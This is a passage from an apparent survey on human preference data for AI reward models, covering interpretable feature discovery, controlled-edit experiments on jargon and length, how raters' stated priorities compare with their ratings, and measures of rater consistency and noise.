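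Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their sparse autoencoder with the top ten from the older Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features significantly predicted votes, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. On LMArena, Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences for Markdown formatting and unsafe answers, and tended to produce general principles about clarity or directness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each method had eight significant features. When one regression included both sets, Inverse Constitutional AI still had eight and the autoencoder had four.

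The two methods also miss different preferences. The sparse autoencoder can find only what the embedding represents, and embeddings can place a correct definition very close to an incorrect one. A language model given the text could detect the error and propose "prefer the accurate answer". However, it proposes reasons it rates as plausible, so it may overlook a strange preference that would be obvious in the numerical data.

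*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) chooses features without using the votes. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes yes-or-no features. The program merges duplicates and drops features true of less than 5% of texts. It then adds one feature at a time, always picking the one that most helps a second language model predict the original texts. The researchers report that preference models built on these features match or beat those built on the expert-chosen features used in compositional preference models.

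Features that help reconstruct a text don't necessarily decide a vote. In the earlier example of two long answers about rice, one says to chill it within two hours and the other within two days. The choice of "hours" or "days" hardly affects how well a model can reconstruct the rest of the answer, but it could decide which answer a careful rater picks. The sparse autoencoder has the same weakness because it also learns to reconstruct its input. Inverse Constitutional AI could propose a principle about dangerous advice, but would drop it if it applied to too few pairs.

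None of these tests on human votes can show whether a method found all the right features, because nobody knows what they are. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, therefore created 200 cover letters with 16 known features to recover, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python. In their method, a language model compares two letters at a time, names the differences and says which letter is stronger on each. A statistical model then gives every letter a score for every feature, using

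P(feature k is mentioned) = σ( f(Δ_k) + γ_k )

P(first letter is called stronger, if k is mentioned) = σ(Δ_k + β)

Δ_k is the difference between the letters' scores on feature k, and f increases with the size of that difference. γ_k is how readily the language model mentions the feature, and β is its bias toward the letter shown first. If the language model doesn't mention a feature, that counts as evidence that the two letters are similar on it.

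The method recovered all 16 features, while language models given the whole collection, or a sample of it, missed some and merged others. This supports collecting many small comparisons instead of asking one model for a summary, although the researchers had made the features nearly independent, which real features seldom are. The scores also describe how letters differ in a language model's judgement, so an analyst would still need to regress human choices on them to learn what people value.

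### Building the features into a reward model

All the methods so far describe votes after people have cast them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead built a reward model, called SARM, that calculates its score from sparse features:

reward = Σ w_i z_i

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using general text. They then discarded the later layers, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features z, and trained the earlier layers and the weights w on preference data. The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any output. GPT-4o named each feature based on passages that activated it.

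SARM breaks every score down exactly into features, and a developer can change the features' weights. When the researchers increased the weight of one safety feature, rewards for safe answers to risky questions rose and other rewards hardly changed. SARM also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a Llama 3 model, so readable features evidently don't have to make a reward model less accurate. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained features.

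The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic behind the scores. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so it may partly represent polite closing lines. A developer who raised its weight to make a model more ethical might get more of these lines. With up to 192 active features, the full explanation of a score is also too long for most people to read.

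*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) uses a smaller set of 256 directions, half more often active in preferred outputs and half in rejected ones. It trains less than 1% as many parameters as a typical reward model, which is useful when labels are scarce. But a small neural network combines the directions into a score, so each direction no longer has a single weight that an analyst can read.

Both designs explain what a reward model rewards. If the model has misread its raters, the explanation will describe the misreading accurately.

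### From correlation to cause

Movva and colleagues found that outputs emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower in Community Alignment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so raters were probably rejecting off-topic answers. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

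This example combines two problems. The feature's name described the outputs' topic but not their irrelevance, and its weight reflected a correlation among the outputs that raters happened to see. Adding control variables helps only with features that someone has measured. Arena's *sentiment control* post acknowledges this limit in its own regression, since cheerful answers may also be better in ways the regression doesn't capture. A regression also can't estimate weights for features that never vary within a pair, although Movva and colleagues' measurable preferences show which features these are likely to be.

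A controlled edit is a more direct test. We take one output, change a single feature, and ask raters to choose between the two versions. To test hedging, for example, we could add "it may be safest to" to the short answer about rice. Any consistent preference must then come from the edit. To separate the effects of hedging and length, we would also need a version with the same number of extra words but no hedge.

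Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this kind of experiment for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. Raters compared the two rewrites, which removes one source of bias because GPT-4o's editing style affects both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves.

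Jargon gave the most striking result. In 2,500 comparisons from an existing training dataset, people chose the output with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one output had it. In the controlled pairs, the majority chose it only 20.9% of the time. Majority voting exaggerates one-sided results, but individual raters would still have chosen jargon only about 30% of the time. The results probably differ because jargon often appears in answers that are better for other reasons, such as expertise. A regression that omitted those reasons would give jargon a weight with the wrong sign.

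Raters preferred the lengthened answer in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For list formatting, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in the training dataset, and even more often in the controlled test, where little else differed.

When the researchers added training examples in which the answer with more jargon, padding or vagueness was rejected, the reward models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure. Edits also make it easy to test an explanation of a reward model, because no person has to judge the result. *RewardExplainer* (2026) rewrites outputs according to a proposed explanation and then rescores them with the same reward model.

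Controlled edits have their own weaknesses. After removing ties and split votes, the jargon figure rests on 91 pairs and the length figure on 89, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 14% to 30% for jargon and 25% to 44% for length. The two jargon figures also come from different prompts and different raters. The prompts were single questions in English. A specialist might also welcome terms that put other readers off.

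It's also hard to change only one feature of an answer. The researchers told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly tests padding. People often like longer answers because they contain more information, and the experiment was designed to exclude that. But in the researchers' example, the longer answer adds a recommendation to exercise "at least 30 minutes daily" and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". A rater who rejected it might have been objecting to the vocabulary. *PrefPalette* (2025) uses similar rewrites to train small models that score individual attributes, so an unintended change there would affect every later score. Before relying on such pairs, a researcher could have people check which features changed and include any unintended ones in the regression.

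## What raters say they value and what they reward

Asking raters for their feature weights is faster than estimating the weights from many comparisons. A rater could score the importance of brevity, caution and directness from 0 to 100 in under a minute. These scores can replace the estimates only if raters know what drives their choices and the analyst can tell which properties of a text they mean by a word like "caution".

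### Reported weights in psychology

Psychologists use a method called policy capturing to check whether people know what drives their judgements. A person judges many cases, and a regression estimates how much weight each piece of information carried. The researcher then compares these weights with the ones the person reports.

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, helps explain why a word and a property of a text may not match. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist guessing the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can't measure a building, so they rely on cues such as the number of floors and the heights of nearby buildings. Two regressions describe the situation:

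true height = Σ b_k x_k + error

estimated height = Σ w_k x_k + error

The x's are the cues, b_k is how strongly each cue is related to the true height, and w_k is how heavily the tourist relies on it. Researchers have studied experts in the same way. In one example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, and researchers compared the physicians' judgements with how long the patients lived.

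Raters face a similar problem with qualities such as factuality. Most raters don't check every claim in an answer about leftover rice, so they may infer its accuracy from its length or confident tone. Someone who values factuality could therefore reward length without intending to.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it mattered, though some may have done so to avoid looking foolish.

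In another experiment, people read a job applicant's file and said how facts such as her academic record had affected their opinion of her. Their reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects on how intelligent they thought she was, but at −0.31 with the effects on how much they liked her. Observers who hadn't read the file and only guessed how such facts would influence someone were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by picking plausible causes. Such explanations can be correct, but people don't need special access to their own minds to produce them.

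Newer evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with weights fitted to their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which made a high correlation easier, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

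How people judge AI outputs is harder to describe because the attributes aren't labeled. A rater who values factuality might see a paragraph about rice with no factuality score, and has to judge from the text how factual it is.

### Seven priorities and twelve features

Chen and colleagues' *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the 29,347 ratings they gave. In PRISM's opening survey, participants had said how important it was that an AI's answers were factual, helpful, well written, creative, safe, varied in viewpoint and in line with their own values. Average importance ranged from 54 out of 100 for reflecting the participant's values to 90 for helpfulness.

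The researchers converted these scores into relative priorities by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by their standard deviation. Someone who gives factuality 90 and everything else 70 has a high relative priority for factuality, while someone who gives everything 90 has no relative priorities.

They then measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were rough measures of the surveyed attributes. The others were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal language, none of which the survey had asked about. In simplified form, their model was

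rating = conversation average + Σ (β_k + γ_k s_k) x_k + error

where x_k is the amount of attribute k in the answer and s_k is the participant's relative priority for it. β_k is the usual weight on the attribute, and γ_k is how much that weight rises when the priority rises by one standard deviation. If people reward what they say they value, γ_k should be positive. The full model also accounts for which AI model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

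Length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher and refusal language with ratings 2.1 points lower, while caution phrases had almost no association. These are correlations, and length is probably partly a proxy for content, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters usually rejected answers lengthened with padding.

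### Three ways to measure an attribute

Whether stated priorities matched the ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. After each conversation, participants scored how factual and helpful their chosen answer seemed, along with other attributes. The researchers used these scores to build two alternatives to the simple text features. They estimated both using data from half of the participants and applied them to the other half.

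| Measure of an attribute | Example for factuality | Average γ (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 ± 0.09 |
| Combination of all twelve features | The combination that best predicts how factual people found their chosen answers | 0.33 ± 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions of the AI model | The average factuality score that other participants gave the model's answers | 0.85 ± 0.23 |

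People who gave an attribute a higher priority favoured models that others perceived as strong on it (0.85). An analysis using only the text features would find no link between people's priorities and their ratings (0.00). The difference between these two values is statistically clear, but the 0.33 for the combined features isn't clearly different from either.

The simple features were poor stand-ins for what people perceived. The short answer about rice contains no numbers, no capitalised words except at the start of sentences, and no caution phrases such as "be careful", so it scores zero on the factuality and safety features, although a reader could easily find it accurate and safe. In the data, the density of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with perceived factuality. But longer answers seemed more factual to participants, as we would expect from the lens model.

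The measure based on other people's perceptions describes AI models rather than individual answers. So it can show that someone who values factuality tends to prefer the more factual models, but not which of two answers from the same model they would choose.

### Requests about length

Participants also wrote comments after their conversations. Chen and colleagues searched these comments using a set of rules, and detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%.

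These requests did predict how people rated length. For each participant, the researchers took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. A difference of 0.5 predicts a length weight about 3 points lower than a difference of zero. That drop is about half the average weight of 5.6, but the person would still tend to favour longer answers, perhaps because PRISM's answers were fairly short.

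The relationship also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it can't just reflect people explaining a rating they had already given. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about the length weight. The rules missed roughly four in five requests, and about a quarter of their flags were false alarms, so the size of the relationship is uncertain.

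Participants' reasons for choosing an answer closely matched how well they thought it did on the attribute in question, but had little connection to measured features such as length. Participants reported their reasons and perceptions together, after choosing, so they may have made the two agree. Movva and colleagues found a closer connection between written explanations and features in Community Alignment, where raters could explain their choices in their own words.

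### Can personal information predict the next choice?

The study found evidence that people differ consistently, especially in how much they reward length. In units of each person's own rating variation, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal.

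Identifying those people is much harder with only about six conversations per person. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. This doesn't show that everyone has the same taste, because simulations in which people did differ by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations. But the evidence for consistent differences depends on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that people differ in how they weight length.

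To test whether this was useful, the researchers predicted which answers participants would rate higher in conversations the program hadn't seen. A pooled model was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered that figure.

| Change to the pooled model | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, using text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, using others' perceptions | +0.02 |
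| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add personal taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, compared with one in 90 for the better pooled model. A developer with only a few conversations per user should therefore improve the pooled model first. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the ratings, so they may be useful for predicting scores rather than rankings.

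### Which explanation fits best

Participants' stated priorities failed to match the text features but did match other people's perceptions of the models. The text features captured little of what participants meant by words such as "factual", which explains both results. Poor self-insight could explain only the first, because if people didn't know what they valued, their priorities should also have failed to match other people's perceptions.

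The match could instead reflect general quality, because AI models that people found factual also tended to seem helpful and well written. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, such as the priority for safety with perceived creativity. The average γ fell to −0.06, from 0.93 in a statistical model that included only this measure of the attributes. Some of the match remained after they removed each AI model's overall perceived quality, so general quality can't explain all of it.

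Averaging is harder to rule out as part of the explanation. Other people's perceptions average many judgements, which cancels some of the noise, while the combined text features predicted individual perceptions only weakly. A less noisy measure would show a stronger match even if it were no closer to what people meant.

Preferences also depended on context, which a single importance score can't represent. The weight on length was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.2 points smaller.

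The data suggest that what raters say they value differs from what they reward mainly because the survey covered different properties from those measured in the answers, though context also contributes. The data don't show that people understand their own taste for length, because the survey had no question about it. A fairer test would be to ask raters how much they value a property and then measure that property in the answers.

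### A second test with fiction and poetry

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) collected far more choices per person. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued, such as rich characters. Each reader then chose one extract from each of 100 pairs of short extracts, most of them written by people. Models trained on a reader's own choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.7% accuracy. The best method based on survey answers was 62.4% accurate for the same readers and 63.4% accurate for new ones.

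The real gap is probably much smaller. The researchers tested each personal model on the same ten or so choices after each of ten rounds of training, and kept its best score. If a model made fresh random guesses each time, its best score would average about 74%. Successive versions of a real model resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller than this, but it could still be large. A logistic regression trained on each reader's own choices, and scored without picking the best of several versions, was about 62% accurate, no better than the survey method.

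The survey method had its own advantage because it also learned from other readers' choices, so some of its accuracy must reflect tastes that readers share. LiteraryTaste, like the PRISM study, found that survey answers predict choices only modestly, but it doesn't show how much better a person's own choices are as predictors.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their survey may have missed important questions, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how what readers say relates to what they choose, or that the two may conflict. One reader's exceptionally strong preference for dialogue gives some support to the first possibility, because the survey's list of textual qualities didn't mention dialogue. Where the survey did ask about something close to the text, the answers could fit the readers' choices. For example, all nine readers in one group said they liked crime, mystery or thriller fiction,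 and the group tended to choose suspenseful extracts.

### What to ask in words

Direct questions are most promising for properties that people can see and name, such as length, lists or whether the answer comes first. They should also specify a situation. In the rice example, a developer would learn more from asking "For a quick safety question, do you want the exceptions or just the answer?" than from a safety score of 95. Questions about broad virtues such as helpfulness and factuality are less useful for telling people apart, because most people consider these virtues very important.

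Comparisons are better suited to trade-offs, such as how many extra words a useful caveat is worth, and are needed for qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences depends on these hard-to-describe qualities. They compared predictions based on written criteria and simple programs with those of a model trained directly on texts and people's judgements of them. The criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

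Those figures probably overstate what a developer could learn by asking raters. Algorithms found the criteria in the data, so the raters didn't have to think of them. The judgements also came from communities and institutions, such as online forums and journals, so they don't show how well one person could describe their own taste.

A developer can also combine the two approaches, as GUIDE does, by using both a rater's statements and their choices to update the same estimates. A request for short answers would then set a starting estimate that later choices could outweigh.

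It would also help to ask raters what they think most other people want, a control that Nisbett and Wilson recommended for studies of professional judgement. If those guesses predict a rater's choices as well as the rater's own stated weights do, asking about the rater's own weights has revealed only common beliefs about what makes a good answer.

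## How often raters contradict themselves

Suppose Ann picks the short answer about leftover rice and Ben picks the long one. They may have different tastes, or one of them may have been nearly undecided and would choose differently tomorrow. Inter-rater agreement, how often different raters give the same answer to the same question, reflects both causes. Repeat agreement, how often one rater gives the same answer when asked again, reflects only the noise in one person's choices.

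The two measures can be very different. If Ann and Ben always repeat their own choices but have zero inter-rater agreement, a model with personal weights could still predict both of them perfectly. If they both choose at random, they agree about half the time, but no model can predict either of them better than chance.

In the similarity study by Qiu and colleagues, each of the eight raters saw three pairs a second time, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases for meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity, and no rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. The raters agreed with each other less about meaning than about form, but because they were this consistent with themselves, the disagreement about meaning probably came from different ways of reading the texts rather than from carelessness.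 However, 24 repeats are very few, and people may have remembered their earlier ratings.

### Agreement between raters

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ann and Ben judge 100 pairs, and each picks the left output 50 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. If they agree on 70%, κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

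Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every answer is the same. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test materials met a requirement. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. The agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero.

In recent studies of AI outputs, agreement between raters was mostly modest. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.41, and they agreed more about law than about the arts or daily life. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, pairs of raters agreed on 49% to 63% of comparisons, and kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. Kappa was higher, between 0.67 and 0.77, in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition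 via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where raters followed a set protocol that left less room for personal taste.

These figures are only roughly comparable because the answer options differ. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an older result in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as answers and 81% when the analysis left ties out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89, but this version of kappa gives partial credit when two raters choose nearby points on a graded scale, so it doesn't mean that they picked the same answer nearly every time.

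### Asking again after three days

Data on repeat agreement is much harder to find for AI outputs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like an assistant to use what it knows about them, includes one of the few direct tests. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both responses but had personal information about the participant for only one. The researchers kept the pairs that differed most in ways this information could explain.

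Participants could call either response much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

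People failed to repeat almost a third of their preferences, even though the researchers had avoided pairs of nearly identical responses. Strong preferences were more stable, which makes sense, but the sample is too small to be sure that strength matters. A gap this large would occur about one time in six even if strength made no difference. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also seems to count as a disagreement, which would make people look less consistent than they would in a forced choice.

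### How well any model could predict an answer

We can use repeat agreement to estimate the best possible accuracy of a model. Suppose a rater gives their own usual answer with probability p each time. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so

repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat agreement of 68% means that a rater gives their usual answer with probability p = 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model does best by always predicting the usual answer, so we can't expect it to get more than about 80% of single answers right.

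The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In the most extreme case, raters are certain about 36% of pairs and toss a coin for the other 64%. They would agree with themselves on 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of pairs, as before, but now even a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. In general, if R is the repeat agreement, the limit lies between

R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2

For the memory study, this gives a limit on accuracy of 74% to 85% for strong preferences and 59% to 71% for slight ones. The researchers' reward model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, so it may be close to the limit. The researchers left slight preferences out of their test because people repeated them so inconsistently. This makes the test cleaner, but the accuracy it measures doesn't apply to ordinary votes, many of which express slight preferences.

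If we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval for repeat agreement runs from about 57% to 77%, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.87. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave the answers. The formula also assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. If people remember what they chose, we will overestimate p, and if their tastes changed over the three days, we will underestimate it.

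Agreement between different experts is the wrong figure to use in a similar calculation, because a model can match one expert more often than a second expert does. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the 71.4% agreement between its experts a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. But if every expert picked the more popular report with the same probability, that probability would be about 83%, and a model that always predicted the popular choice would match a single expert's answer that often. A model that knew which expert was answering might do better still.

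Agreement with the majority can mislead too. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) found that 76% of listeners agreed with the majority about clips from commercial speech systems, counting only clips with a clear majority. But when the researchers randomly split each clip's 15 listeners into halves, the two halves chose the same winner only 53% of the time. For an older dataset with more obvious faults, the halves agreed 81% of the time. As AI systems improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart, we should expect more votes like those on the commercial clips.

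We can still learn what a rater usually prefers. If p is 0.8, the majority of three independent answers matches the rater's usual answer about 90% of the time. The limit applies to predicting single answers, which is how researchers normally test their models. For example, the pooled model of Chen and colleagues predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly on PRISM, but without planned repeats we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the model rather than from raters' inconsistency.

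### Answers without a preference behind them

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, because participants sometimes typed the same thing twice and received the same reply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used these to ask whether ratings reflect preferences at all. They found 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

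The researchers divide responses into four kinds, including non-attitudes and constructed preferences. The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some survey questions had little connection with their later answers to the same questions. He concluded that many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so their answer may change if they think of different considerations next time.

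The table shows how Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which one person gave conflicting scores to exactly the same reply from the same model.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
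| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

These categories are useful because they need different remedies, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is. The researchers classified only conflicting scores, and they had to guess what the raters were thinking. They labelled all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind them. But someone might like a greeting the first time and find it tedious the third time, or mark it down because another model's greeting on the same screen was better.

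### What counts as the same question

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs. This figure could be higher than 19.9% just because it counts each rater equally, while the 19.9% counts each pair equally. Suppose one person has 80 pairs and 8 conflicts, and four others have 5 pairs and 3 conflicts each. The pooled rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, but the median person's rate is 60%.

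The appendix suggests another explanation. In a much larger pool of 43,933 matched pairs of exchanges, 54.9% had conflicting scores, close to the median of 56.4%. The exchanges in each pair seem to share a prompt but not necessarily a response. Participants rated several responses to the same prompt, so many of these conflicts may just be different scores for different outputs, which is what the task asked for. The 56.4% is therefore weak evidence that people contradict themselves.

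Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs had identical responses, and the 44 classified cases are the ones that also came from the same model. For the rest, the researchers used embeddings to decide that two exchanges were similar enough, and embeddings can miss differences that people care about.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied wording, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating also fell from 80 to 65, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect of the wording. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. These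 results depend on one researcher's judgement that each pair of prompts asked for the same thing.

### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

The researchers report that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency without relying on repeated questions, they grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

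That measure can penalise careful raters. Someone who gives 10 to a question about storing medicine safely and 95 to a request for help poisoning someone will look inconsistent if both prompts belong to the same theme, while a strict rater who gives both 95 will look consistent. This may help explain why the raters who looked consistent gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of raters, but also for 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Some of the flips may therefore reflect a change in who was voting rather than better data. The researchers say it's an open question whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

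They also answer several objections to their broader argument. The researchers argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the conflicts, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. They also argue that errors don't necessarily average out in large datasets, because effects like those of the reactor wording push many answers in the same direction. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is or how much it harms trained models.

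Another objection is that better statistical models of noise could account for all these inconsistencies. The researchers reply that a single noise model can't distinguish raters who have no opinion from raters whose answers depend on the wording. I find this convincing for wording effects, but ordinary noise models do solve part of the problem.

### What noise models can fix

The simplest extension of Bradley–Terry gives each rater r a slope, β, that represents how reliably they respond to a difference in utility:

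P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_r · (u_A − u_B))

A slope of 1 gives the standard model, and a slope of 0 means the rater guesses. Another extension adds a lapse rate, λ, which is the share of questions that the rater answers without paying attention:

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − λ) · σ(u_A − u_B) + λ/2

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes versions of both. They make similar predictions for close pairs but not for obvious ones, as this table of the chance of picking the better output shows:

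| Model | Utility gap of 0.4 | Gap of 1.4 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 60% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Slope of 0.5 | 55% | 67% | 98% |
| Lapse rate of 20% | 58% | 74% | 90% |

The slope suits a rater who is vague about small differences but reliable about large ones. The lapse rate suits a rater who occasionally clicks without reading, and it stops one careless click from distorting the estimates. At a gap of 8, the standard model gives the worse output about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning, so a single surprising vote shifts the utilities a lot. A 20% lapse rate raises that chance to 1 in 10.

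Both models can treat an unusual taste as noise if they fit the same utilities to all raters. If most people like short answers and Ben consistently prefers long ones, the program will give him a slope near or below zero. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods that use negative slopes to detect raters who systematically reverse their answers, and these methods could misidentify Ben as one of them. Repeated questions would show that he answers consistently and needs his own utilities.

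Position effects need a further term, b, for how much the rater favours whichever output comes first:

P(first output preferred) = σ(u_first − u_second + b)

Randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring one AI model over another, but the bias can still add noise to individual votes. Wedgwood and colleagues found that people picked the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. The human average is reassuring, but some people could favour the first response and others the second, and these biases would cancel out in the average.

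For graded answers, *Beyond Binary Preferences* distinguishes random labels, which a tired rater might give, from a consistent habit of overstating or understating preferences. A rater who calls every small difference "significantly better" could still give the same answers on every repeat, so an analyst would have to estimate that rater's thresholds to correct for the habit.

### When a rater's state changes

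Models usually keep each rater's slope and lapse rate fixed, but people's attention can change as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images. One worker, chosen as an extreme case, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. Runs of identical labels grew longer in later batches, most clearly for two of the three, while agreement between the labellers fell. A lapse rate that rises during the work could represent both patterns.

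Changes that many raters share are harder to correct. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit datasets for them. If a fraction f of votes come from raters in a changed state, and that state raises the probability of preferring A by δ, the recorded preference becomes

p̄ = p₀ + f·δ

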